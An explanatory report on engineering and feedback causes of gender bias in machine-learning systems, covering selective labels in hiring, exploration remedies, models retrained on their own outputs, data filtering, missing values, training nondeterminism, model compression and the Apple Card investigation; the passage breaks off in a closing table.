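An employer learns how well people do a job only if it hires them. If a screening system underestimates women and rejects them, it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. A system can also distort its own evidence by retraining on labels or text it produced. Either way, bias can develop after the system has passed its tests.

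### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers call these outcomes selective labels, because an earlier decision determines who gets one. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will miss the next hearing only if the judge releases that person. The problem affects testing as well as training. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decision process the system is meant to improve.

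One common way to fill in the missing labels, according to Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) in *Hiring as Exploration*, is to count everyone whom recruiters did not interview as a failure, which turns past rejections into evidence against similar applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows mathematically that naive solutions do not guarantee fairness over time. Its method predicts the missing labels and accounts for how uncertain those predictions are. In partly simulated settings, this method did about as well as a system with access to every outcome.

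### Two failures and no second chance

Suppose women and men both succeed in a job 60% of the time. An employer has hired 200 men, of whom 120 succeeded, and its hiring system then selects two women. After that, the system always selects from the group with the higher success rate so far.

| Results for the two women | Chance | Women's success rate so far | What the system does next |
|---|---|---|---|
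| Both fail | 16% | 0% | Hires only men |
| One fails | 48% | 50% | Hires only men |
| Both succeed | 36% | 100% | Hires women until their rate falls below the men's |

If both women fail, the system never hires another woman, because the men's success rate can't fall to zero. If only one fails, the same thing almost certainly happens, because the men's rate is very unlikely to drop below 50% after 200 hires. The system can correct an overestimate of women's success rate because it keeps hiring women and collecting their results, but an underestimate persists because the hiring stops.

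The employer can't see the bias in its results, because men succeed just as often as women would have, so the overall success rate stays at about 60%. Waiting for more data doesn't help, because all the new data are about men.

Differences between individual applicants can help correct an underestimate of a group. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models unprejudiced firms that share their hiring results and learn separately how to interpret the records of two equally skilled groups. If women are the smaller group and each vacancy attracts one man and one woman, an underestimate of women tends to correct itself, because eventually the man is so weak that the firm hires the woman and learns from the result.

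If many men apply for each vacancy, at least one usually looks good enough, and firms may never hire a woman again. The proof covers vacancies with one woman and more than log₂ *N* men, where *N* is the number of hires. For 1,000 hires, that is about ten men per woman. This ratio is extreme, but the proof does not show that smaller imbalances are safe. Exclusion also harms the firms in this model, because they sometimes pass over the best candidate.

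### Exploration and who pays for it

The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option in order to learn from the result. One method ranks each group by the highest success rate that is still plausible, so a group with little evidence gets the benefit of the doubt. A rough margin for a rate based on *n* hires is 1.96 × 0.5 / √*n*. After the two failures, the scores are:

| | Hires | Success rate so far | Margin | Score |
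|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2 | 0% | 69 points | 69% |
| Men | 200 | 60% | 7 points | 67% |

The system therefore tries a third woman. If she succeeds, the women's score rises to 90% and more women get a chance. If she fails, the score falls to 57%, and the system will probably hire only men from then on. A fixed margin of this size makes permanent exclusion less likely but still possible. Komiyama and Noda use a margin that widens with the total number of hiring decisions, and prove that the average loss per hire then shrinks towards zero.

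In this example, exploration does not reduce the average number of successful hires, because women are just as good as men. But the employer cannot know that beforehand. If the less familiar group's true success rate were 40%, 20 trial hires would produce about 8 successes instead of 12.

The firm that takes this risk bears the loss, while every other firm can learn from the result. Komiyama and Noda therefore propose a public subsidy equal to the margin. The subsidy can end once firms have enough data, so its total cost stays almost flat however many people they hire. They also examine the Rooney Rule, an American football policy that requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate. An interview gives an underestimated candidate a chance to show more than her record does, but the rule can deny a stronger man a place among the finalists. Komiyama and Noda think a temporary rule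 would reduce that unfairness.

Li and colleagues tested exploration on real applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. The decision was whether to interview an applicant, and the label was whether the firm then hired them. Two models learned from the firm's interviews in 2016 and 2017, then selected applicants from 2018 and 2019, updating after every 100. One picked the applicants it predicted were most likely to be hired. The other explored by adding a bonus for applicants unlike those in its data.

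| Who chose the interviewees | Share later hired | Women | Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 34% | 9.4% |
| Model without exploration | 32% | 41% | 4.2% |
| Model with exploration | 27% | 38% | 24.3% |

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, since the firm never interviewed many of the people the models selected. By these estimates, exploration led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews over 16 months, though some of its benefit might come later.

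Exploration greatly increased the share of Black and Hispanic applicants selected, but the model without exploration selected more women. A likely reason is that women made up about a third of the applicants, so neither model's estimates for them were especially uncertain. The exploration bonus also depends on the whole application, so a man with an unusual career can receive a larger bonus than a woman with a typical career. An employer that wants to correct a mistaken estimate of women specifically would have to check that women receive the bonus.

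The models could add a candidate's result to their data only if recruiters had also interviewed that candidate, so they learned more slowly than live versions would. Managers' judgements determined the label, and exploration does not remove any prejudice in those judgements.

### New stereotypes about invented groups

Language models can become biased in a similar way without retraining, because they learn from earlier results in the same conversation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), at Princeton and the University of Chicago, demonstrated this with a simulated hiring task in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. They told each model it was a hiring consultant in a fictional city whose residents came from four ancestral villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The groups were invented and were not genders.

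In each of 40 rounds, each model saw a vacancy and chose among four applicants, one from each village, knowing nothing else about them. It earned a point if the hire worked out, which happened 90% of the time for every group in every job. The models still began to favour different groups for different kinds of work. On an index where higher numbers mean more sorting, people who did the same task scored 0.84, while leading models averaged 1.39. Newer and larger models tended to do worse than older ones.

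This sorting can happen without a run of bad luck. If a model recommends a Tufa lawyer, the hire will probably succeed. That success is a reason to recommend another Tufa lawyer, but it isn't evidence against recommending an Aima one. The models also lost no points by sorting, so their reward didn't discourage it.

Telling the models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, had limited effects. A change to the objective worked much better. Wu and colleagues offered a bonus for variety:

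bonus = 1 / (1 + earlier hires from this group for this kind of job)

The first Tufa hire for a given kind of job earned an extra point, the second earned half a point and the third earned a third of a point. With this bonus, most models spread the groups more evenly than random choice would have, and more evenly than people with the same incentive did, but Gemini remained biased.

Better information also helped. In a similar task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced the index by 0.70 on average. Adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo reduced it by 0.42, so the models' responses depended on whether the extra facts were relevant.

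The equal success rates are artificial. Wu and colleagues warn that a diversity bonus can lower overall success if groups really differ, for example in education. It is also unclear how the result applies to gender. A model that has already learned stereotypes about women and men might sort them faster than it sorts invented groups, or its training against gender bias might limit this sorting. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

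Even so, the experiment shows a weakness in ordinary testing. Newer models did better on standard bias tests, which use single questions, but worse over 40 linked decisions. A gender-swap test on a model with no history could therefore miss a bias that forms during use.

### Retraining on a system's own output

A system can also learn from its own outputs. Suppose people use software to tag their photographs and post the results online, and the developer later collects them to train the next version. Any mistakes in the tags become training labels. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) simulated this using the same collection of photographs in which Zhao and colleagues had found exaggerated links between women and cooking.

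They started with 20,000 pictures and added 5,000 in each round. People had labelled some of the new pictures, and the latest model labelled the rest. The researchers then retrained the model from scratch. For activities in which women made up about 70% of the people in the original data, the table shows the share of people whom the model labelled as women:

| | Model labels half of the new pictures | Model labels 80% of the new pictures |
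|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 90% |
| After 16 rounds | 95% | 97% |

Most of the increase came from the first model, before any feedback, but the feedback removed much of the remaining variety. Activities with mostly men shifted in the opposite direction.

Fresh human labels limit the drift. If each model adds no more than *δ* percentage points to the bias in its training data, Taori and Hashimoto prove that, under certain conditions:

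total amplification ≤ *δ* / human-labelled share of the new data

With a *δ* of 2 points, a starting share of 70% could rise to at most 74% if people label half of the new pictures, and to 80% if they label a fifth. In the photograph experiment, *δ* was about 20 points, so the limit was above 100% and did not restrict the share. A model that chooses labels in proportion to their probability, instead of always choosing the most probable one, has a smaller *δ* but gets more labels wrong.

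Results for text are more mixed. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had a small language model write professional biographies, trained it on them, and repeated this five times. The model either completed real biographies or wrote new ones after seeing three examples. After each round, they tested how well it identified people's occupations from biographies written by humans. The gap score measures how differently the model performed for women and men in the same occupation, and the knowledge score is the percentage of correct answers on a general multiple-choice test.

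| Round | Gap, finishing real biographies | Knowledge | Gap, writing new ones | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 13.2 | 42% | 13.2 | 42% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42% | 16.4 | 41% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 40% | 18.8 | 39% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 36% | 15.6 | 29% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 34% | 13.9 | 27% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32% | 13.5 | 25% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before the usual measures of quality do. The first round supports this, because the gap grew while knowledge barely changed. In later rounds, the model clearly lost knowledge too. The main sign that quality was holding up was that the model kept getting better at predicting text, but they measured this on each round's training data, which the model had largely written itself.

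When the model wrote new biographies, the gap grew and then shrank almost to its original size. It may have shrunk because the model got worse. By the fifth round, the model's knowledge score was no better than guessing and its accuracy on occupations had fallen from 80% to 72%. A model that recognises fewer occupations may have less room to treat women and men differently. A separate test compared stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped versions. There was no clear trend in how often the model favoured the stereotyped version, but the difference between the likelihoods it gave the two versions rose with both methods, from 2.9 to about 4.

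Bias can also settle at a stable level. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) followed a small Google model over three rounds of generated training examples and found that gender bias moved towards a similar level wherever it started. Three rounds is few, but the result fits the idea that a model shifts the data towards its own level of bias, which can reduce a strong bias as well as increase a weak one.

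### What supervision would have to watch

A team supervising this kind of hiring system needs to track how many recent outcomes the system has for women in each type of job. If that number is falling, the system is learning less about women and its estimate for them is becoming outdated, even if every hire succeeds. The number is therefore a better warning sign than accuracy among the people hired.

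The team also needs some evidence about people the system would reject. It could hire a few borderline applicants at random, or use differences in how strict recruiters are. At the firm that Li and colleagues studied, chance determined whether an applicant got a stricter or more lenient recruiter. The results of applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient show how other borderline applicants might have done.

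Developers of systems that retrain on new data have to record which labels and texts came from a model. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began to watermark machine translations for this reason. Developers should also run the same test on human-made data for every new version, with separate results for each occupation. They should compare each version with the original too, because small changes can add up even when no single update looks alarming.

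Before launch, a team can run the system through a long series of simulated decisions in which women and men succeed equally often. The team should repeat the series many times with different early results, because a single run might happen to start with two women who succeed.

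## Which ordinary engineering errors produce gender bias?

A team can choose a sensible objective, supervise the training and still end up with a biased system because of how it handled the data or the code. Engineers filter the training examples, fill in missing values, run the training and often shrink the finished model so that it needs less computing power. Each step can change how the system treats women and men.

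Some of this bias comes from implementation mistakes, but more of what has been documented comes from choices that worked as planned and had side effects nobody had checked for.

### Filtering the training data

Before training DALL·E 2, an image generator released in 2022, OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how this also changed the balance between women and men in the data. OpenAI trained classifiers to catch nearly all the unwanted pictures, even if that meant losing many harmless ones. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's content policy.

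To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. When asked for "a ceo", the first copy produced more men than women, while the second produced almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the image captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

OpenAI suggests two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may themselves have been biased, through their implementation or the way OpenAI defined the categories.

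The caption counts explain only part of the change in the pictures of chief executives. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, the filters would have left 86 captions with "woman" for every 94 with "man", so women's share would have fallen from 50% to about 48%, a small shift by comparison. The filters may have removed far more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the generator may have exaggerated the new imbalance, as image classifiers do.

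OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the original dataset or the filtered one, and used the answer to calculate a weight:

weight = P(original dataset | picture) / P(filtered dataset | picture)

If the classifier gives an 80% chance that a picture came from the original dataset, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The filters made pictures of this type scarce, so each remaining example counts four times. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would learn broad categories of picture instead of copying the filters' exact rule.

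The classifier needed no explicit information about gender. In the example with equal starting numbers, full correction would require weights of 1 / 0.86 = 1.16 for pictures of women and 1 / 0.94 = 1.06 for pictures of men, so each picture of a woman would count about 9% more than a picture of a man. With OpenAI's actual weights, the frequencies of both words came within about 1% of their original values, and the retrained generator behaved much more like the one trained on unfiltered data.

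This correction only undoes the effect of the filters. Reweighting does not change the unfiltered generator's existing tendency to favour men as chief executives, and it cannot bring back a type of picture that the filters have removed completely. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that, for the next version, the company made its broad filters less strict and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual images, partly to reduce the bias against generating women.

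OpenAI wanted the original filters to remove nearly everything objectionable, even if that meant some false alarms, and they mostly did. The loss of pictures of women was therefore mainly an unforeseen effect of a design choice. If the classifiers mistook ordinary pictures of women for sexual ones more often than they did pictures of men, that part of the loss was closer to a true mistake.

### Cleaning and missing values

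Real records contain blanks, which the software has to handle somehow. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and both groups average eight years of experience. The figure is missing for 10% of the men and 30% of the women, perhaps because more women have had career breaks that the form could not record. Assume for simplicity that the applicants with missing figures also average eight years.

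| What the software does with a blank | Men's average | Women's average | Records left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads it as zero | 7.2 years | 5.6 years | 1,000 men, 1,000 women |
| Fills in the average of the known values | 8 years | 8 years | 1,000 men, 1,000 women |
| Deletes the record | 8 years | 8 years | 900 men, 700 women |

Reading blanks as zero creates a gap of 1.6 years between equally experienced groups. In general:

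artificial gap = (share of women with a blank − share of men with a blank) × (real average − value filled in)

Here that is 0.2 × (8 − 0) = 1.6. Filling in the average closes the gap between the groups, but a woman with 15 years of experience and a blank in her file now appears to have eight. A team can also add a column that marks which values were missing. This separates recorded values from filled-in ones, but because women have three times as many blanks, it also gives the model another clue to an applicant's gender.

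Deleting incomplete records may do little harm if the remaining women are typical, as the census experiment by Ceccon and colleagues suggests. Deletion is riskier when the women removed have something in common. If most of them took a career break, for example, the system learns very little about applicants who did.

Whether any of this is a mistake depends on the specification. A program that is supposed to record years of experience but turns "unknown" into "none" has a bug. Deleting incomplete records is usually a deliberate choice, and a team can carry it out correctly without noticing whose records it has deleted.

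### An analogy from an airline

One clear case of a coding error that affected only women comes from software that didn't use machine learning. *Boeing 737-8K5, G-TAWG* (2021), a report by the AAIB, the British agency that investigates air accidents, describes an airline's check-in system after an upgrade in 2020. The programmers worked in a country where "Miss" meant a child and "Ms" an adult woman, so the system gave women with the title "Miss" a child's standard weight of 35 kg instead of the 69 kg for a woman.

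On 21 July 2020 a flight left Birmingham for Majorca with 38 women listed as children. The aircraft weight given to the pilots was 1,244 kg too low. The same document listed 65 children, although the flight plan had predicted 29. The crew noticed the difference, but the captain thought the number was high but plausible because passengers had been changing their plans at short notice during the pandemic. The take-off was safe because the engine thrust used was marginally more than the real weight required.

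The airline had known about the fault for 11 days. Staff had found three women listed as children on the first flight after the upgrade and had begun to correct the titles by hand. On 17 July the programmers added an automatic correction, but it worked only on passengers who had not yet checked in. The staff making the manual corrections did not work at the weekend, and online check-in for the Birmingham flight opened early on Monday, before anyone had corrected the bookings.

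The people who prepared the upgrade had discussed passengers' titles in training meetings, but not how a title determined the weight assigned to a passenger. None of the acceptance tests covered titles.

A hiring system could contain the same kind of error. If its code treated "Miss" as a child's title, it might reject applicants with that title as too young to work, while every man with the title "Mr" passed the age check. Such bugs tend to affect people whose records differ from what the programmer expected. Women are more exposed to them because their titles vary more and they change their surnames more often.

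### A reversed sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes another analogous error, which had nothing to do with gender. Researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to write text that people rated highly, but a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people rated lowest. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, though its language remained fluent. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the error only when it had finished.

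That error was impossible to miss once somebody read the output. A reversed sign in a fairness correction could be much harder to notice. Suppose a team wants to minimise this objective, with both quantities in percentage points:

error rate + 0.1 × gap between women and men

| | Error rate | Gap | Correct objective | Objective with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.0 | 10 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
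| Model B | 4.2 | 2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The correct objective selects model B, but if a programmer types a minus instead of a plus, training selects model A, whose gap is five times as large. Model A has a slightly lower error rate, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would think the change had helped.

### Identical training runs with different results

Training involves chance even when the code has no bugs. The computer usually starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order. Programmers can make these random choices repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which the computer generates them. But two runs with the same seed can still produce different models.

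One reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Modern chips do many calculations in parallel, and the order in which they combine the results can vary. The differences are tiny, but they can grow over thousands of training steps.

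In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) measured how much fairness varies when the same training is repeated. They reproduced 27 ways of training image classifiers, 22 of which included a correction for bias, and ran each one 16 times with the same data, settings and seed. In the most extreme case, a system that classified photographs of celebrities, the gap between women and men in favourable predictions ranged from 27.3% to 39.9% across its 16 runs.

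Two runs of another system scored 17.9% and 20.4% on a measure of unequal selection rates by gender. A US legal case had used 20% as the limit, so the first model would have passed and the second failed. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) argues that such results raise questions about the fairness of the process that produced the models, as well as of each model. An applicant rejected by the second model might reasonably ask why the employer had not used the first.

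The widest range came from a system with a correction for bias and is not typical. Some systems without a correction varied by less than 0.1 points on the same measure. Corrections can make bias vary more between runs, as in 36 of the 103 comparisons where a correction reduced bias.

A single training run can make a correction meant to reduce bias look useful when it is harmful. In a test on pictures of objects, not people, one run with a correction had a bias score of 6.1%, compared with 7.8% for a run without it. Over 16 runs, the average was 8.7% with the correction and 7.4% without. Only 11 of the 32 relevant papers that Qian and colleagues surveyed had used several identical runs.

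Changing the seed adds variation. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes an earlier experiment with 25 copies of BERT, a language model, that differed only in their seeds. The copies varied significantly in fairness, which led the researchers to question the value of common corrections for bias.

In a more recent study of speech recognition, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model with different random seeds and different settings for how tightly it condensed the audio. In a balanced comparison of nine runs, the seed explained 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, but only 9% of the variation in the gap between women and men. The audio setting explained 88% of the variation in the gender gap. An engineer who condensed the audio to save computing power could therefore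 change the gender gap without changing anything explicitly related to gender.

The seed still matters when somebody compares two systems. If *σ* is the standard deviation of a fairness measure between runs, then two single runs have to differ by about:

1.96 × √2 × *σ* ≈ 2.77 × *σ*

before the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. Ginjala and colleagues measured gender fairness by dividing the error rate for the worse-served group by the rate for the better-served one. With a *σ* of 0.193, the threshold is 0.53. If one system makes 1.3 times as many errors on the worse-served group and another makes 1.7 times as many, the difference of 0.4 could be due to the seed alone. The estimate of *σ* comes from only six runs, so the threshold is rough.

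Ordinary testing would not have shown how much these six runs differed, because their error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on recordings similar to the training data. On a more varied public collection, the rates differed by up to 8.57 points. Training on a larger and more diverse set of recordings reduced the seed's influence in most comparisons but did not remove it.

Treating one training run as representative of the method is an avoidable error. The random variation between runs is not itself a bug, because the code does what its designers specified. Qian and colleagues suggest that developers could use this variation by training several times and choosing the fairest model. This is sensible if the developers test the chosen model again on new data, because the fairest of 16 models on one test set probably scored well partly by luck.

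### Compressing the finished model

Developers often compress a model so that it fits on a phone or costs less to run. One method, pruning, removes some of the model's weights. Another, quantisation, stores each weight less precisely, for example with 4 bits (16 possible values) instead of 16 bits (65,536). Overall accuracy may hardly change, but the few additional errors can affect one gender more than another.

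Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained a system to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Removing 95% of its weights reduced accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. The researchers stress that the rate at which the system wrongly labelled men as blond rose by 49.5% in relative terms, compared with 6.3% for women. The actual rates give a different impression:

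| | Men, original | Men, pruned | Women, original | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond but missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

The 49.5% increase for men is half a percentage point. The share of blond women that the model missed rose by almost eight percentage points, which was a larger increase than for blond men in both absolute and relative terms. The overall error rate rose by about a quarter for each sex. So whether pruning was worse for women or for men depends on which error matters and whether one measures the increase in percent or in percentage points.

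Hooker and colleagues attribute the uneven damage from pruning to rarity, because blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures and blond women 14%. But the rarity of blond men doesn't explain why other men were wrongly labelled blond, since the dataset contains many non-blond men. Their better evidence for rarity is that uncommon attributes were overrepresented in the pictures on which the original and pruned systems disagreed. Pruning was still a minor cause of the errors on blond men, since the original system already missed nearly two-thirds of them.

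Compressing a language model seems to change mainly the answers it was already unsure about. If a model gives a stereotyped answer a 49% chance and a neutral one 51%, a small rounding error in its weights can reverse the choice. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 versions compressed by quantisation. On one of their tests, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. Across the tests, uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

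The switches went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the averages. On a set of questions that gave too little information for a definite answer, biased answers about men rose by 1.6 percentage points across all the models, but by 18.6 points in one small model with 4-bit weights. Larger models were not consistently more stable, but storing weights with 8 bits instead of 4 reduced the number of changes in behaviour by a factor of four to six.

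*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) found that compression's effects on women and men can also cancel out. The researchers used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers, identified by jobs such as secretary. After one kind of 3-bit quantisation, a Llama model's preference for the stereotyped answer rose by about 6 points in the male examples and fell by about 4 in the female ones, while the overall figure barely changed. Under a form of pruning, the preference fell by 53 points for secretaries but by only 2 points overall. The estimate for secretaries is very uncertain (the plausible range is 14 to 78 points) because it depends on few examples.

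Other studies find that compression tends to increase stereotyping. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) report slightly more stereotyping in the answers that models write, especially after strong compression. When they measured which of two sentences a model assigned a higher probability, the preference for stereotypes tended to weaken. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for the increase. As the researchers compressed three models further, the models chose "unknown" less often when the given information could not answer a question, and relied on the most common association instead.

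These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different levels of compression. Hua and colleagues did not go below 4 bits, while Marcuzzi and colleagues also tested 3 bits, where some models lost much of their general ability. Mild compression may mostly change uncertain answers in either direction, while severe compression may also make a model worse at recognising that a question has no clear answer. Compression is a deliberate choice to save memory, but a company makes a mistake if it tests the original model for gender bias and relies on that result to release a compressed version.

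### Why the public record contains so few bugs

Confirmed cases of an ordinary bug making a machine-learning system treat women worse are very hard to find. The airline's error involved conventional software, and the reversed reward had nothing to do with gender. Amazon's recruiting tool is only a suspected case because its specification is not public.

Attempts to catalogue failures have the same problem, because news reports seldom contain enough detail to tell a bug from a bad design. Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, list 28 causes and divide them into omissions, which roughly match design flaws, and commissions, which roughly match implementation flaws, though they acknowledge that the two overlap. They classify Amazon's tool as an omission because its data contained too few women, and think it probably learned from the old CVs of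 Amazon's best-performing employees. That is another guess about the label, which Dastin's report never identified.

Firms have several likely reasons not to publish the details. An account of a bug that rejected women could help those women sue, embarrass the firm and reveal how its product works. Once an engineer has corrected the code, most firms have no obligation to tell the people the bug affected, who usually do not know that it contributed to their rejection. Many bugs are probably never found, because nobody compared the results for women and men.

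Aviation offers an example of better documentation. The British agency published an account of the "Miss" error although nobody was hurt and the take-off was safe. It explained the programmers' assumption, the missing test and the failure of the first correction. However, staff had not filed a safety report when the error first appeared, and the investigation followed a later, larger failure.

Research code is also difficult to check. Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found a working package for reproducing the results in only 4. A bug in one of the others could have produced or hidden a gender gap, and outsiders would have been unable to find it. This is one reason to study errors in engineering practice more, as Raji and Dobbe have called for.

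The shortage of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence of how common such bugs are. The cases firms publish are also unlikely to be representative. OpenAI described its filtering problem along with a fix that worked, but a company that discovered a bug after rejecting thousands of women would have much less reason to write about it.

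## Which failures are easiest to detect?

An implementation mistake is probably the easiest failure to detect for a team that can read the code, because the team can compare what the system does with a written description of what it should do. A specification error is harder to detect, since a system can score very well on the wrong objective. An oversight failure may be the hardest, because nobody produced the result that would have revealed the harm. No published study appears to have compared detection rates for all three, so this ranking is based on reasoning alone. It also doesn't hold for outsiders, who cannot read the code but sometimes notice an unfair result before the company does.

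### Noticing a gap, judging it and tracing its source

Detecting a bias can mean noticing that women and men fare differently, showing that the difference is unjustified, or finding its cause. An employer that records applicants' gender can easily calculate selection rates for women and men and, with enough applicants, will notice a ten-point gap. Showing that the gap is unjustified requires a trustworthy measure of who was qualified, and finding the cause requires the system's specification, training labels and code.

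Outsiders have less information. A rejected applicant knows only her own result. Researchers can learn more if the public can use the system, and paired adverts let them separate the effects of a platform's choices from those of the market. But as Imana and colleagues explain, these auditors can use only the features available to any advertiser and see only totals for each group. They can show that the platform's algorithms cause a skew, but not whether the objective or a bug is responsible.

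### The Apple Card complaints

Apple launched a credit card in August 2019 with the bank Goldman Sachs, which decided whom to accept and how much to lend. On 7 November the web entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. The couple filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score, according to MIT Technology Review's *Apple Card is being investigated*. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his own limit was 10 times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets.

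David's wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, wrote in *About the Apple Card* (2019) that she had no debts and had never made a late payment. Apple Card staff told her, "It's just the algorithm." A manager then raised her limit to match her husband's, without a real explanation.

RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) called the episode "a rather tidy example of an algorithm audit". Comparing spouses' credit limits resembles a gender-swap test because spouses share their money, but they can differ in any other fact the bank uses. Couples with similar limits also had little reason to post about them.

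New York's financial regulator investigated and reached a different conclusion. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression analysis of nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers. A simple regression of this kind might look like:

credit limit = *a* + *b* × credit score + *c* × income + *g* × woman

Here "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, so *g* is the gap between women and men whose records are otherwise the same. The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or of a neutral policy with an unlawfully unequal effect.

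The bank could also explain its decision about each person who had complained to the department. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit histories. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

An invented example shows how a large gap can disappear in such an analysis. Suppose the bank gives $15,000 to anyone with a long credit history and $5,000 to anyone with a short one:

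| | Long history | Short history | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 30% | $12,000 |
| Women | 40% | 60% | $9,000 |

Women's limits are $3,000 lower on average, but every woman gets the same limit as a man with the same credit history, so *g* is zero once the analyst holds credit history constant. Whether the limits are fair depends on whether people with short histories are less likely to repay. If many wives have short histories only because the family's loans were in their husbands' names, and they would repay just as reliably, credit history is a poor proxy. An analyst relying on the regression would mistake that specification error for a legitimate difference.

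The department itself warned that income, assets and credit history often reflect past racial and gender discrimination, and that lenders who build and test models on old lending data can perpetuate that discrimination. Its finding is still much stronger evidence than a few couples' complaints, because a large general penalty for women would have been hard to miss among so many applicants. But the department published neither the estimated gap nor a full list of the facts it held constant, so outsiders cannot check how much of the raw difference those facts explained.

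The complaints did expose poor customer service. The bank had made customers wait six months before they could appeal their limits, and it dropped that rule within days.

An unequal result can be unlawful in the United States even if the lender has a business reason for it. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues explain in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) that a company must stop using a tool if a less discriminatory one would meet the same business objective. Somebody has to build and compare alternatives to show that such a tool exists, which two spouses can't do by comparing their credit limits.

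### What can each failure be compared with?

A "test oracle" is whatever a software tester uses to determine the right answer. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, explains that oracles are harder to find for fairness because a tester has to compare outputs for different groups and choose among definitions of fairness that can conflict. Ordinary software can usually be judged by a single output.

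A tester can detect an implementation mistake by comparing the software's output with its specification. For example, a tester could have exposed the airline's "Miss" error in minutes by entering an adult passenger with that title and checking that the software assigned her a weight of 69 kg.

A system with a specification error passes tests of this kind. The American health program predicted costs well, as its objective required. Researchers exposed the fault by examining patients' chronic illnesses, which the objective did not include. An employer would need a similar independent measure of ability, and managers' prejudices might affect that measure too.

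An oversight failure may leave no measurement to inspect. A team that never split its results by sex, for example, has no recorded error rate for women. Anyone with the authority to ask for that rate can easily confirm that the check was missed, but it is difficult to find out whether any harm went undetected as a result.

A test that measures the wrong thing can hide a problem better than no test, because the company then has a reassuring result to show. Zollo and colleagues show that a generative AI system can perform equally well for different groups and still lead to fewer Black and Hispanic job candidates being selected than white ones. In their other case studies, the measured bias depends on how testers try to provoke biased responses, whether the conversation has several turns, and settings that users can change after release. They designed these cases to show that a discriminatory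 system can pass common tests, not to measure how often this happens.

Missing checks also get little attention as a cause of unfairness. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025) counted the causes mentioned in sources outside academic journals and found 112 passages about data, 48 about model design and only 8 about gaps in evaluation and transparency. These counts don't measure how often each cause occurs, but they are what one would expect if missing checks are hard to notice.

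| Failure | How to detect it | Access needed | Typical blind spot | Known case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation mistake | Test the code and data against the specification | Code, data and specification | Situations for which nobody wrote a test | An airline's check-in system counted women titled "Miss" as children (not machine learning) |
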